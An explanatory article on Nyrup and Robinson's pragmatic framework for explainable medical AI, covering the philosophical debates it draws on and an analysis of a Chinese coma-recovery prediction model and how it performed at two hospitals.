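# Explanatory pragmatism: Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson's framework for explainable medical AI

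## What problem is the framework meant to solve, and what ideas does it start from?

Explanatory pragmatism is a philosophical account of what it means for an artificial intelligence (AI) system to be explainable. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson proposed it in *Explanatory pragmatism* (2022), a paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* that deals mainly with medicine. Their central claim is that a system can be explainable only to someone, for some purpose. Nyrup is a philosopher of science who worked at the University of Cambridge when the paper came out and became an associate professor at the Centre for Science Studies at Aarhus University, Denmark, in September 2023. Robinson is a computer scientist who specialises in human-computer interaction, the study of how people work with computers. According to the University of Cambridge, her projects include designing clinical decision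 support tools for intensive-care doctors, which are software that informs diagnosis, prognosis or choice of treatment.

### Black boxes and the call for transparency

Programmers choose a machine learning model's general form, but they do not write its rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. A deep neural network may have millions of these numbers, and Andrés Páez explains in *Axe the X in XAI* why seeing them all would tell a person so little. Each input passes through many layers of connected nodes, and each layer transforms it in a nonlinear way. In a linear model, a patient's age has a fixed effect on the prediction, but in a nonlinear model its effect depends on the values of all the other inputs. People call such a model a "black box" because they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets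 from one to the other in a way that helps them reason about it.

Doctors may have to act on such outputs when a great deal is at stake. Nyrup and Robinson's example is a model that researchers in China built to predict whether patients with disorders of consciousness (conditions after brain injury in which awareness is absent or minimal) would recover within twelve months. A prediction of no recovery could lead to the withdrawal of life support. The developers wrote that their model had "good interpretability", and this remark interested Nyrup and Robinson more than the model's accuracy did. It is hard to say exactly what the remark means, or whom it should reassure.

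Promises of this kind respond to a widespread demand. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 84 sets of ethical principles and guidelines for AI, issued most often by companies and government agencies. Transparency was the most common theme, appearing in 73 of the 84, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Nyrup and Robinson cite the figure for transparency as a sign of how seriously policy makers and technology companies take the black-box worry. But Jobin and colleagues grouped eight terms under transparency, including communication, disclosure and "showing" as well as explainability, interpretability and understandability. A guideline that covered only the disclosure of how companies use data could therefore count among the 73.

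The guidelines agreed on little beyond the word "transparency". Some called for organisations to disclose source code. Others called for disclosure of a system's limitations, the evidence for using it, who is responsible for it, or the money invested in it. Most of those that gave a reason presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, but some cited legal duties or public trust, and a few linked it to democracy. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main proponents of audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions.

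### One word, many demands

Those technical solutions come from explainable AI (XAI), research that tries to make AI systems or their outputs understandable to people. Nyrup and Robinson found the same disorder there. Researchers who speak of explaining "the AI" may mean a whole model, one component of it, an individual decision, several interacting models, or the process by which a team designed the system. According to Páez, some XAI methods explain a single prediction by looking for the input features that made a difference to it, for instance by altering the input slightly and checking whether the output changes. Others explain the model as a whole, usually by building a simpler model, such as a decision tree, whose outputs approximate the original's. A doctor who knows which features affected one patient's prediction may still not know how the model behaves across a ward.

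What people need to know also varies with the work they do. Nyrup and Robinson point to a team led by Mark Sendak that built and deployed a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians were not interested in an explanation of what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause. They wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which types of decision they had built it for.

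Without a definition of explainability, technical researchers have to keep checking that they are still working towards the right goal. Engineers, doctors, interaction designers, regulators and ethicists all take part in the discussion, so two of them can disagree about whether a system is explainable without noticing that they are talking about different things.

Some philosophers concluded that the term is not much use. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher instead applied existing theories of scientific explanation to neural networks. In one of these theories, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. On their reading, a full list of a network's weights (its trained internal numbers), together with the input, explains why the network classified an image as it did, however long the list is. Páez objects that a trained network is nothing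 like a set of general laws, and prefers to speak of "understandable AI". A more practical difficulty is that if the list of weights is enough, every neural network already has an explanation, and the doctor is no better off.

Nyrup and Robinson want to keep the term "explainability" but define it in a way that several disciplines can share and that still allows for differences between audiences and situations. They build this definition from two ideas in the philosophy of science, where scholars had long known that one phenomenon can have several good explanations.

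### Explanation as something people do for an audience

Nyrup and Robinson hold that the same fact can have several valid explanations, and that any of them can be the best one, depending on who is asking and why. For example, a physiologist can explain why a cheetah can run at up to 120 kilometres an hour by describing its build, muscle structure and metabolism. An ecologist can point out that cheetahs need the speed to hunt the fast prey they live on. A third explanation traces the series of speciation events from which the cheetah emerged, but a vet treating a lame cheetah would have little use for it.

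The verb "explain" can take different kinds of subject. A cold explains a sore throat, the germ theory explains infections, and a doctor explains how a vaccine works. Philosophers disagree about which of these uses is basic. Carl Craver and Michael Strevens think it is the first. On their view, an explanation is a set of facts in the world, and what people say to each other is an attempt to convey some of those facts. Nyrup and Robinson adopt the communicative view, on which the doctor's use is basic.

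In *Scientific Explanation* (2016), Angela Potochnik argues for this priority using the example of vampire bats. Bats that have hunted successfully regurgitate blood to feed members of their brood that have not. The evolution of cooperation explains why they share food, while their anatomy explains why they regurgitate blood. Craver and Strevens can accept this, since these are two different questions. Potochnik therefore asks a single question: why do the bats share food selectively, rather than not at all? One answer is that an unsuccessful hunter runs a high risk of starving, so bats that share food and receive it in return do better than bats that don't share. Another is that the habit passes down the generations, either through genes or because the young learn it from those who raise them. Each answer would be correct, but it would explain nothing to a researcher who wanted the other.

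David Lewis would answer that *the* explanation of an event is the whole truth about its causal history, and that the explanations people give are extracts from it, trimmed to suit the listener. Potochnik replies that combining the two bat explanations would make a worse explanation for either audience. Including the details of inheritance in an account of why sharing is beneficial would wrongly suggest that the benefit depends on those details. Potochnik leaves the full defence of this reply for another occasion, and a follower of Lewis could still insist that how a habit spreads is a different question from why it is beneficial. Nyrup and Robinson don't need to settle this dispute, because a hospital needs explanations that somebody gives to somebody else, and Lewis agrees that the listener shapes those.

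Nyrup and Robinson treat explanations as communicative acts in which an explainer conveys information to give an audience some relevant understanding. This makes them speech acts, things people do by speaking, such as promising or warning, which can succeed or fail at their purpose. Paul Franco, in *Speech Act Theory and the Multiple Aims of Science* (2019), distinguishes explaining from describing by what counts as success. A description should be literally right in any context, whereas an explanation should bring understanding to a particular audience. Franco adds that the criteria for judging scientists' explanations to non-scientists go beyond strictly scientific ones. People can also use explanations to mislead or to win unearned trust. Nyrup and Robinson compare this with lying, which only works because listeners generally take assertions to be sincere.

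Potochnik holds that a successful explanation must cite something on which the phenomenon really depends, such as a cause. Daniel Wilkenfeld, in *Functional explaining* (2014), demands almost nothing of the information itself. For Wilkenfeld, explanations are whatever brings about understanding under the right circumstances and in the right sort of way, a notion he admits is "somewhat permissive". Nyrup and Robinson side with Wilkenfeld. This gives them a single notion of explanation that covers all three cheetah answers and puts no limit in advance on what an XAI tool may provide. But it also means that only "relevant understanding" can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. "The right circumstances" is vague as well, since Nyrup and Robinson give examples, such as an audience that pays attention and makes an effort, but no full account. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A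 Communication-First Account of Explanation*, make a similar complaint about earlier work in this tradition, which they call "programmatic and informal", and offer a formal model that draws on cognitive science.

### Understanding as the ability to draw inferences

Wilkenfeld thinks that explanation could not be defined through understanding until recently, because philosophers had no account of understanding as more than a feeling. Nyrup and Robinson use an inferentialist account, on which understanding requires the ability to draw the relevant practical and theoretical conclusions from what one knows. Suppose someone has learned from an authoritative textbook that the hard disk stores programs, that most computers need stored programs to function, and that overheating can break components. If their computer stops working and it never occurs to them that the hard disk may have broken, or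 that they should look for sources of heat before it happens again, we would hesitate to say that they understand computers, however many facts they can recite.

One source of the idea is de Regt and Dieks's *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003). On their account, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculation. A doctor who can tell roughly how a prediction would change if the patient were twenty years older, without rerunning the model, meets a similar test. De Regt later made scientists' skills the main thing that varies with context. He developed the view in his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the criteria may be too easy to meet, since just-so stories seem able to pass them.

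Wilkenfeld's definition, from *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), is more general and covers people and works of art as well as theories. A thinker understands an object if they could make small changes to their mental representation of it that would let them manipulate the object or draw effective inferences about it. Someone who has only memorised the textbook doesn't meet this definition, because they cannot adapt what they memorised to the machine that has just stopped. Context determines which changes matter and how effective the inferences have to be.

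Nyrup and Robinson cite Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, to support the claim that talk of understanding depends on context, but Kelp rejects Wilkenfeld's definition of understanding and offers two counterexamples. In the first, a being knows everything and how it all connects, but cannot draw any inferences. Kelp thinks it would still understand everything. This case matters little for medicine, because people who ask for explainable AI want knowledge that doctors can use. The second case is harder to dismiss. A storyteller makes up a detailed history in which the Indian elephant descends from pygmy elephants on the ocean floor, and can easily adapt it and reason from it, but doesn't understand elephants any better as a result. Kelp proposes measuring understanding by how much well-connected knowledge a person has.

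So being able to use a representation easily may not be enough for understanding. This matters for AI because a neat but false account of a model could lead a doctor to reason fluently towards the wrong conclusion. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, treats accuracy and ability as separate merits of a state of understanding, while Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, drops the requirement of accuracy altogether. Nyrup and Robinson also don't make truth a general requirement for understanding. In their framework, how accurate the audience's conclusions have to be depends on the purpose at hand.

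Nyrup and Robinson use a fridge to illustrate how a purpose determines which inferences count. When Mo says "I understand how my fridge works" in everyday conversation, he may mean only that he can use it to keep food fresh. When the fridge breaks, he exclaims that he doesn't understand it. He hasn't forgotten anything, but the purpose has changed from storing food to repairing the fridge, so different inferences count. In an example of Wilkenfeld's that Kelp discusses, only the level of the standard changes. Primary school teachers may rightly say that a pupil understands the geography of Scotland, while a committee hiring a geography professor would have to say that the same person doesn't. In the fridge example the task itself changes, and someone could be good at one task and hopeless at the other.

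Mo sets the purpose here, even though he is talking about Jill. Whether he is right that Jill understands the fridge depends on whether she can repair it, even if she has no interest in fridges and no intention of coming over. Nyrup and Robinson include this feature in their definition of explainability. When the developers of a medical model call it interpretable to physicians, the people discussing the model decide what physicians must be able to do with it, just as Mo does for Jill. A regulator and a software company may decide this differently.

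## How does the framework define explainability, and does it let anything count as an explanation?

Nyrup and Robinson's definition combines the communicative view of explanation with the inferentialist view of understanding. In a conversational context C, a phenomenon P is explainable to an audience A by an explainer S to the extent that S can give A information that enables A to draw the inferences about P that the purposes salient in C require. The question of whether a system is explainable, or more explainable than another, has no answer until someone specifies the phenomenon, audience, explainer and context.

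### Filling in the definition

The phenomenon P may be a model, a whole system or a single prediction, so no one can assess a claim about "the AI" without knowing which of these it refers to. The explainer S may be a person, a person with an XAI tool that extracts the relevant information, or a program that generates explanations by itself. Explainability depends on what S can convey, so a model may be explainable by the engineer who built it but not by the doctor who reads its scores to a family.

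The audience A must become able to draw certain practical or theoretical conclusions, and the conversation C determines which ones by making some purpose salient. Explainability comes in degrees because A may be able to draw some of these conclusions but not others. Nyrup and Robinson offer no way of counting or weighting them, so the definition cannot produce a score, though it can support a judgement that a tool leaves doctors unable to do something important.

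Information can improve explainability without being what most people would call an explanation of the system. The clinicians who used Sendak's sepsis tool wanted to know how its developers had validated it. Knowing this makes the tool more explainable to them because it helps them judge when to rely on it, even though a validation report doesn't explain how the model works. Nyrup and Robinson accept this. They offer a test of whether a system is explainable, and do not claim that all information that passes the test is an explanation of the system.

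To apply the definition, they suggest asking four questions in order:

1. To whom does the system need to be explainable, and why?
2. What inferences does this audience need to draw to achieve that purpose?
3. What information does the audience need in order to draw them competently?
4. Who is supposed to supply the information?

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the risk that loan applicants will default, and a consumer group complains that the model is not explainable to applicants. The group wants applicants to be able to challenge mistaken refusals. To do this, an applicant must be able to tell whether a refusal rested on a wrong figure, which requires knowing which figures the model used and roughly how much each one mattered, but not the model's internal numbers. The explainer is probably a bank employee at a counter. If that employee has no access to this information, the complaint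 is correct, even if the bank's engineers could answer every question about the model.

### Whose purpose counts

As in the fridge example, the people who claim or deny that a system is explainable set the purpose, and Nyrup and Robinson call their conversation the speaker context. In the loan example, the consumer group and the bank are the speakers and the applicants are the audience. What the applicants want doesn't directly affect whether the model is explainable to them, unless they join the discussion.

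The definition is harder to apply when speakers in the same conversation have different purposes. The bank may think applicants only need to know the main reason for a refusal, while the group insists that they should be able to contest the refusal. Neither purpose is then the salient one, so there is no single verdict on explainability. Nyrup and Robinson would have the two sides state their purposes and argue about them directly. That is sensible advice, but the definition then settles whether something is explainable only after the speakers have agreed on a purpose, or at least agreed to consider one for the sake of argument.

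Nyrup and Robinson contrast their approach with three earlier accounts, which they describe as starting from the interests of the audience or of people in a certain role. This description fits some of the accounts better than others. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, give the example of the question "Why is that car red?" In a physics lesson, a good answer is that it reflects light with a wavelength of about 625 to 740 nanometres. If the owner usually prefers other colours, a friend may want to hear that the dealer had only red cars left. Besold and Uckelman require an AI system's output to meet several conditions to be an effective explanation. It must communicate effectively, be sufficiently accurate and true, and satisfy the user's "epistemic longing", so that the user feels the search for an explanation is over. Nyrup and Robinson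 mention only the longing, so the account sounds more subjective than it is.

Besold and Uckelman conclude that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because what each person knows and wants to know is private. But on Nyrup and Robinson's definition, people can and do make such judgements about others. For example, a regulator could find that a system is not explainable to patients even if every patient was satisfied with the explanations they received.

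In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six roles: the creators of a system, the operators who enter data and receive outputs, the executors who make decisions based on those outputs, the decision-subjects whom the decisions affect, the data-subjects whose personal data went into training, and the examiners who audit the system. A person's role shapes their goals, which in turn shape what makes the system interpretable to them. Roles can be hard to assign. In a scenario where a system advises on diagnosis and treatment, Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the executor was the doctor, who is answerable for the treatment, or the patient, who ultimately decides on it.

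Goals also clash. In another of their scenarios, a military system helps recognise a person whom a commander may order soldiers to kill or capture. That person is a decision-subject, and may want to know how to avoid detection. In a milder case, a loan applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, and the lender worries that applicants will game the system. Tomsett and colleagues expect the system's owners to manage these clashes, for instance by giving different roles access to different kinds of explanation. Nyrup and Robinson would first ask what each person *should* be able to do. Few people would say that a military target should be able to evade the system, but whether an applicant should be able to improve their score is much less obvious. Two people who disagree about that may also disagree about whether the model is explainable, even if they agree on every fact about the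 model and about what applicants know.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, builds on the same six roles but is closer to Nyrup and Robinson than their contrast suggests. Zednik asks what people need to know to perform their role. A bank teller has to know to enter the date of birth with the year first. A back-office employee has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk, and an examiner has to find out whether the model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk. These needs don't depend on what people want to know, so an examiner who didn't care about discrimination would still have to find out. According to Zednik, operators mostly ask *what* the system does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Executors, examiners, decision-subjects and data-subjects mostly ask *why*, and answering them requires relating the inputs and outputs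 to features of the world, such as a person's actual income. For these people, making a system transparent means "looking out" at its environment rather than looking inside it.

The remaining difference is that Zednik's roles have norms built in, whereas Nyrup and Robinson want people to argue about the norms. Zednik finds it reasonable that European data protection law may entitle people to learn which factors led to a decision but not how the system represents those factors or calculates the result, because personal data belong to the person while the data structures belong to the company. This is a claim about what decision-subjects should be able to do, and a critic could reply that applicants who cannot check the calculation cannot properly contest the decision. Zednik takes a position on this question in assigning questions to roles, but in Nyrup and Robinson's framework the speakers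 have to answer it separately before they can say whether the system is explainable.

Nyrup and Robinson's framework does not rank purposes or give guidance on trade-offs between explainability and other goals. They hold that people have to settle these matters through independent ethical argument. This neutrality lets engineers, doctors and ethicists use the same definition while disagreeing about values, but the framework does not specify what a regulator should demand of a company.

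Nyrup and Robinson also say that providing more explanations is one way to improve poor explainability, and reducing how much needs explaining is another. A hospital could replace a complicated model with a simpler one, or train its staff to reason better about the model it has.

### Stars, coma patients and the word "big"

If any purpose can be salient, it seems that almost any information could be a good explanation for someone. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a version of this objection in 1987 against Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic theory of explanation. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, applies it to machine learning. Räz accepts that context can determine what a question means. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may be a question about why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or about why he chose the apple over the pie. Räz objects to letting context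 also determine what kinds of facts can answer the question. If a rejected applicant asks which small changes to their application would have reversed the decision, the answer has to draw on facts about the model's boundary between acceptance and refusal, regardless of what the applicant would like to hear.

Nyrup and Robinson test their framework on an example adapted from Kitcher and Salmon. An AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the relatives ask why. Suppose the only purpose salient in the conversation is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. If the relatives believe in astrology, an account of how the stars influenced the patient's condition might do this very well. Nyrup and Robinson accept that it would be a good explanation in this conversation.

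Nyrup and Robinson deny that this makes explanation a matter of opinion. Once the speakers have specified the audience and the purpose, it is an objective question whether a piece of information helps that audience draw the inferences it needs, and much information will not. They compare explanations with things that people call "big". A length of 18 centimetres is big for an insect but not for a human being, and 260 picometres is big for an atom. Almost any size is big by some standard, but whether something is big by a given standard is still a matter of fact. Similarly, astrology may provide a good explanation in one peculiar conversation and a bad one in nearly all others. A coma patient's relatives usually want a story that is at least partly true, and astrology cannot give them one, because the stars don't affect comas and the model doesn't use them.

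The comparison with "big" is a good answer to the charge that the framework leaves no objective standard, but a less convincing answer to the charge of triviality. "Big" is always about size, and context only changes how large something must be to count as big. With explanations, context can change what people are measuring, from accuracy to coherence. "Useful" would be a closer comparison. Whether a corkscrew is useful for opening a bottle is an objective matter, but nobody expects useful things to have much in common. Nyrup and Robinson can reply that all good explanations improve the audience's ability to draw inferences. That requirement excludes a kind word that calms a patient's relatives but gives them nothing to reason with.

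In the astrology case, though, even this common element is rather weak. The definition requires inferences about the phenomenon, and Nyrup and Robinson say that the audience must draw them competently. Relatives who reason from the stars will reach false conclusions about both the patient and the model. One could therefore argue that their inferences about the prediction aren't competent, and that the astrological account would fail the framework's own test. Nyrup and Robinson don't argue this, because they want the purpose to determine how accurate the inferences have to be.

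Nyrup and Robinson suspect that their critics want to be able to dismiss astrology by saying that it explains nothing, and they argue that critics lose little by giving this up. Where truth matters, critics can still object that astrology is false. Its defenders will disagree, but they would disagree just as much if good explanations had to be true by definition. Where someone claims only to offer the relatives a coherent story, critics can object that offering only this is paternalistic and possibly manipulative, since medical ethics widely accepts that patients should receive truthful information about their condition and the basis for decisions about it. Nyrup and Robinson think this is a stronger criticism than disputing whether the story counts as an explanation. They also want to leave room for the opposite view in some cases, such as the argument that a meaningful narrative about the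 end of life matters more than accuracy for a terminally ill patient.

This defence works well against a sincere astrologer, but less well against a company that knowingly offers a false account of a model because customers find it reassuring. If a law or contract requires an "explanation" without stating a purpose, a critic who defines explanations as true can say that the company has not provided one. A critic using Nyrup and Robinson's framework must first show that the purpose was something other than reassurance. That will usually be easy, but the framework makes it important for anyone writing such a requirement to say what the explanation is for.

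Besold and Uckelman deal with the same worry by expecting some approximation to the truth in every context, although they leave open how much. People once explained thunder by saying that Zeus was throwing thunderbolts or that Thor was banging his hammer. Such an account could satisfy the listener's longing and even guide action, for instance by prompting a sacrifice to make the thunder stop. But it falls far short of the truth, so Besold and Uckelman can say that it is not a very good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson, by contrast, count the astrological account as a good explanation in its context.

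### Do explanations have to be true?

An explanation of an AI prediction can be wrong about the world, as when someone says that the stars caused a coma, or wrong about the model, as when someone says that a prediction depended on age when it depended on a brain scan. An explanation can be right about the model even when the model is wrong about the world. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. An explanation that pointed to the snow was right about the model, and useful because it revealed that the model had learned the wrong thing about wolves. Most of the debate about truth in XAI concerns accuracy about the model.

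Three years before Nyrup and Robinson's article, Páez argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explanations in the traditional sense are out of reach for black-box models. Philosophers of science usually require an explanation to be true, since otherwise the phlogiston theory of combustion would count as one. Páez thinks nobody can trace the true causes of a particular decision by an opaque model, and so proposes aiming for understanding, which tolerates some falsehood. A subway map, for example, distorts the distances between stations and the routes of the tunnels to make the network easier to understand, but it still has to show the correct lines, stations and intersections.

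Páez relaxes the truth requirement by making understanding the goal instead of explanation. He does not conclude that false accounts are explanations, and he warns that if people call anything that helps them understand a model an "explanation", the word will lose its definite meaning. This complaint could be made about Nyrup and Robinson's broad use of the word, although Páez was writing about earlier work and Nyrup and Robinson do not cite his paper. Páez also wants understanding to be objective. He argues that a simplified stand-in for a model should be as faithful to the original as possible, with its limitations fully disclosed. In his view, how close the fit must be depends on the stand-in's users and their purposes. Nyrup and Robinson agree about the role of purposes, but they set no minimum standard for faithfulness or disclosure.

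Räz thinks an explanation must be graspable and have some basis in fact, and that these two requirements are in tension. A complete history of a model's output, including all the training data, would be true but far too large for anyone to take in. Making it manageable requires omitting or deliberately distorting parts of it, which sacrifices some truth. Räz sees this as one threat to the objectivity of explanations. The other is dependence on the audience, because an explanation becomes subjective if its success depends on what each individual can grasp. In science, a community decides whether an explanation is graspable, which limits this dependence, but Räz thinks neither threat is fully avoidable.

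At a minimum, Räz demands that people label simplifications as simplifications. Even this is difficult, because people tend to drop the labels when they repeat an explanation. Explaining every way a simplified account departs from the full one may overwhelm a layperson, but leaving the differences out may mislead them. Räz suggests that an expert could guide each person through the differences according to their goals. This takes much more effort than giving everyone the same simplified account, and a doctor with a queue of patients may not have time for it.

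Fleisher defends explanations that are partly false about the model against what Fleisher calls the rationalisation objection. Boris Babic and colleagues have forcefully argued that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact, give people only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher's main example is LIME. To explain why a model refused a loan, LIME creates many slightly altered versions of the application, with a different salary or level of debt, and records the model's decision on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to these decisions, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original, and reports which features mattered most in the formula. The formula works quite differently from a neural network and sometimes gives different answers, so critics object that it offers little real understanding of the network.

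Fleisher replies that scientific models have the same two features and still provide understanding. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they did not interact. This false assumption simplifies the law and indicates that the interactions make no important difference in many conditions. A model of food sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, to isolate the long-term benefits of sharing. Likewise, LIME leaves out the effects of large changes to an application because applicants are more likely to be able to make small ones.

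This shows that a false account of a model can provide understanding, but a particular LIME explanation might still fail to. Scientists know fairly well when the ideal gas law is accurate, but Fleisher concedes that XAI methods often lack this kind of support. He also concedes that two methods may disagree about which features mattered most to the same decision. A doctor who sees only one explanation would have no way of knowing about the other.

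Nyrup and Robinson's framework is compatible with much of what Räz and Fleisher say, though neither discusses it. Nyrup and Robinson can accept that a simplified account of a model is a good explanation if it supports the inferences the audience needs, and a bad one if its errors would mislead the audience. They also think that some degree of truth or predictive accuracy is a salient goal in most scientific and medical conversations. Unlike Räz, however, they do not require every explanation to have a basis in fact.

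Fleisher holds that when a decision deprives someone of a loan, a job or their freedom, that person has a right to the true reasons for it. On this view, a bank that tells an applicant their income was too low, when the model actually relied on something else, fails to respect that right, even if the answer seemed helpful. Nyrup and Robinson could agree by saying that the explanation's purpose is to let the applicant judge whether the treatment was justified, which a false reason would prevent. But on their account someone has to argue for that purpose, whereas Fleisher treats truth as part of the right itself.

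## What does the framework show about a real clinical prediction tool?

Nyrup and Robinson distinguish five obstacles that can stop an audience from drawing the inferences it needs, and use them to examine the recovery model whose developers had praised its "good interpretability".

### Five obstacles

- Secrecy: the explainer has the information but cannot or will not share it, for example because it is a trade secret.
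- Technical literacy: the audience receives the information but does not know the mathematics or the vocabulary, such as what it means to "optimise" a model.
- Complexity: the audience understands the information, but there is too much of it to reason with in the time available.
- Semantic mapping: the audience can follow what happens inside the model but cannot connect its parts with concepts they already use to describe the world.
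- Domain knowledge: the audience can make that connection but does not know enough about the subject to draw the further conclusions they need.

Nyrup and Robinson use a traffic example to distinguish semantic mapping from domain knowledge, which are easy to confuse. A system predicts congestion from a city's traffic camera images. Its rule for one junction is very simple. The more activity there is in a certain group of pixels, the more likely congestion is. But if those pixels are scattered across several cameras and don't correspond to any road or place, even this simple rule doesn't help a traffic engineer, because the system lacks an adequate semantic mapping.

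Suppose instead that the pixels show the turn-off onto a main road leading to the junction. The engineer can see why the rule works, and can ask whether it will still work when roadworks divert that road's traffic around the junction. But if the pixels show a car park in a different part of the city, the engineer knows what they depict but lacks the domain knowledge to understand why it matters or when it might stop mattering.

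The obstacles need different remedies. A course in machine learning can improve technical literacy, and an XAI tool can simplify a complex model. Neither would help the engineer understand why the car park matters, which requires learning about the city. If nobody knows why it matters, the system remains partly unexplainable, even though its rule fits on one line.

### A simple model of recovery

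Song, Yang and colleagues (2018) presented the recovery model in *Prognostication of chronic disorders of consciousness using brain functional networks*. Their patients were all at least a month past a brain injury. Most were in a vegetative state, awake but showing no awareness. The others were minimally conscious and showed slight, inconsistent signs of awareness.

The model has nine inputs. Four are clinical: the patient's age, how long the disorder has lasted, and two variables that encode whether the cause was trauma, a stroke or lack of oxygen. The other five come from scanning the patient at rest with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Three measure how closely a brain region's pattern of connections resembles the pattern in healthy people, and two measure whether activity in a pair of regions rises and falls together.

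A linear formula multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results to predict the patient's later score on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a bedside test of responses scored from 0 to 23. Song and colleagues fitted the weights to 63 patients at a military hospital in Beijing and chose 13.9 as the cut-off that best separated those who recovered consciousness from those who did not. They then tested the model on 25 other patients from the same hospital, scanned on a different machine, and on 24 patients from a hospital in Guangzhou. It classified 88% of patients correctly in each test set.

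Nyrup and Robinson find three grounds for calling this model interpretable. First, it has low complexity, and a statistical method ranks its inputs by importance. Second, it has a good semantic mapping, because its inputs describe the brain in terms that neuroscientists already use. Third, there is some relevant domain knowledge about its most informative input. This input is the relation between a region in the default mode network, which is involved in inward-directed thought, and one in the executive control network, which supports active exploration of the outside world. In healthy people, activity in these regions tends to move in opposite directions. An earlier study found this opposition between the default mode network and networks for outward-directed tasks in patients who recovered consciousness, but not in patients with impaired consciousness.

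One input is more like the car park, though. It measures the connection between the middle cingulate cortex and the right primary visual cortex, and Song and colleagues do not discuss why this should help to predict recovery.

They do say that the model's interpretability should reassure physicians and scientists. Nyrup and Robinson point out that these people may need reassurance for different reasons, and consider three purposes: further research, deciding whether to deploy the model, and clinical reasoning.

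### Further research

Researchers need to compare the model with other findings about the brain and work out what its correlations might mean. Nyrup and Robinson judge the model highly explainable for this purpose because its formula is short and its inputs are familiar. Other scientists have used it this way. *Auditory Stimulation Modulates Resting-State Functional Connectivity in Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome Patients*, for example, relates the finding about opposed networks to a study of patients with recent brain injuries, in whom the opposition broke down and then returned to normal as they recovered consciousness.

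Researchers also need some statistical knowledge to avoid reading too much into the formula. Song and colleagues selected the five brain inputs from 253 candidates, using data from only 63 patients. The formula accounted for 65% of the variation in these patients' later scores, but the figure fell to 28% when they corrected for a model's tendency to fit its training data too closely. Anyone can read the weights, but another sample of patients might have produced rather different ones.

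A complete semantic mapping is not always desirable in research. Scientists often use machine learning to find unexpected correlations, and Nyrup and Robinson note that scientists would miss these if they insisted that every part of a model fit existing knowledge. But they could hardly make sense of a correlation unconnected to anything they knew. Nyrup and Robinson think a minimal mapping may be enough for exploratory work, whereas hospitals should stay closer to accepted knowledge.

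### Moving the model to another hospital

Suppose a physician has to decide whether to use the model at a new hospital, where patients differ from those in the study in age, income or genetic background. Testing it there first would be safer, but would cost money and delay any benefits. Without a test, the physician has to judge whether the correlations in the formula will hold for the new patients, which philosophers of science call extrapolation. Extrapolation always depends on background knowledge, because the new population may lack something the correlations require, or contain something that disrupts them.

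Much of this knowledge does not exist yet. Nyrup and Robinson cite studies that link activity in the default mode network to childhood poverty, meditation, depression, antidepressants, inflammation and Alzheimer's disease. Nobody knows whether any of these also affect the network after a severe brain injury. If childhood poverty does, the model may work less well at a hospital with many poor patients, and its failures in one group could go unnoticed if its overall accuracy is good. Neuroscientists are still working on the basics. In *The role of coupling among brain regions between the default mode network*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined 30 patients to learn how the network interacts with a region involved in arousal.

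Nyrup and Robinson conclude that the model is only partly explainable for this purpose. A physician who knows what the inputs represent can at least identify the risks.

The two test sets show that the worry is realistic. The counts below come from the patient-by-patient tables that Song and colleagues published with their study.

| | Beijing test set | Guangzhou test set |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered | 12 of 25 | 6 of 24 |
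| Correct predictions | 22 of 25 (88%) | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Correct "will recover" predictions | 10 of 11 (91%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Correct "will not recover" predictions | 12 of 14 (86%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Correct "will recover" predictions, vegetative patients only | 7 of 8 | 0 of 3 |

Although the model was equally accurate in Beijing and Guangzhou, its predictions of recovery were much more reliable in Beijing. Ten of the eleven there were right, which is 91%, though Song and colleagues give 92% in one place. Part of the gap arose because a smaller share of the Guangzhou patients recovered, so false positives made up more of the predictions of recovery. If the model's error rates had been the same as in Beijing, about 78% of its predictions of recovery in Guangzhou would have been right. The rest of the gap reflects a higher false positive rate, 3 in 18 in Guangzhou against 1 in 13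 in Beijing, and that difference could easily be chance.

The results for vegetative patients are more troubling. None of the 16 vegetative patients in Guangzhou recovered, and all three false alarms were among them. A doctor there who expected minimally conscious patients to recover and vegetative patients not to would have been right about 22 of the 24, one more than the model. In Beijing, a doctor using the same rule would have been right about only 16 of the 25, compared with the model's 22. These numbers are too small to prove much, but a physician in a third city would want to know which of the two hospitals theirs resembles, and they can't learn that from the formula. Another prognostic score, described in *Neurophysiological predictors of full clinical consciousness recovery in patients with DoC*, also performed unevenly, predicting outcomes better for vegetative patients than for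 minimally conscious ones.

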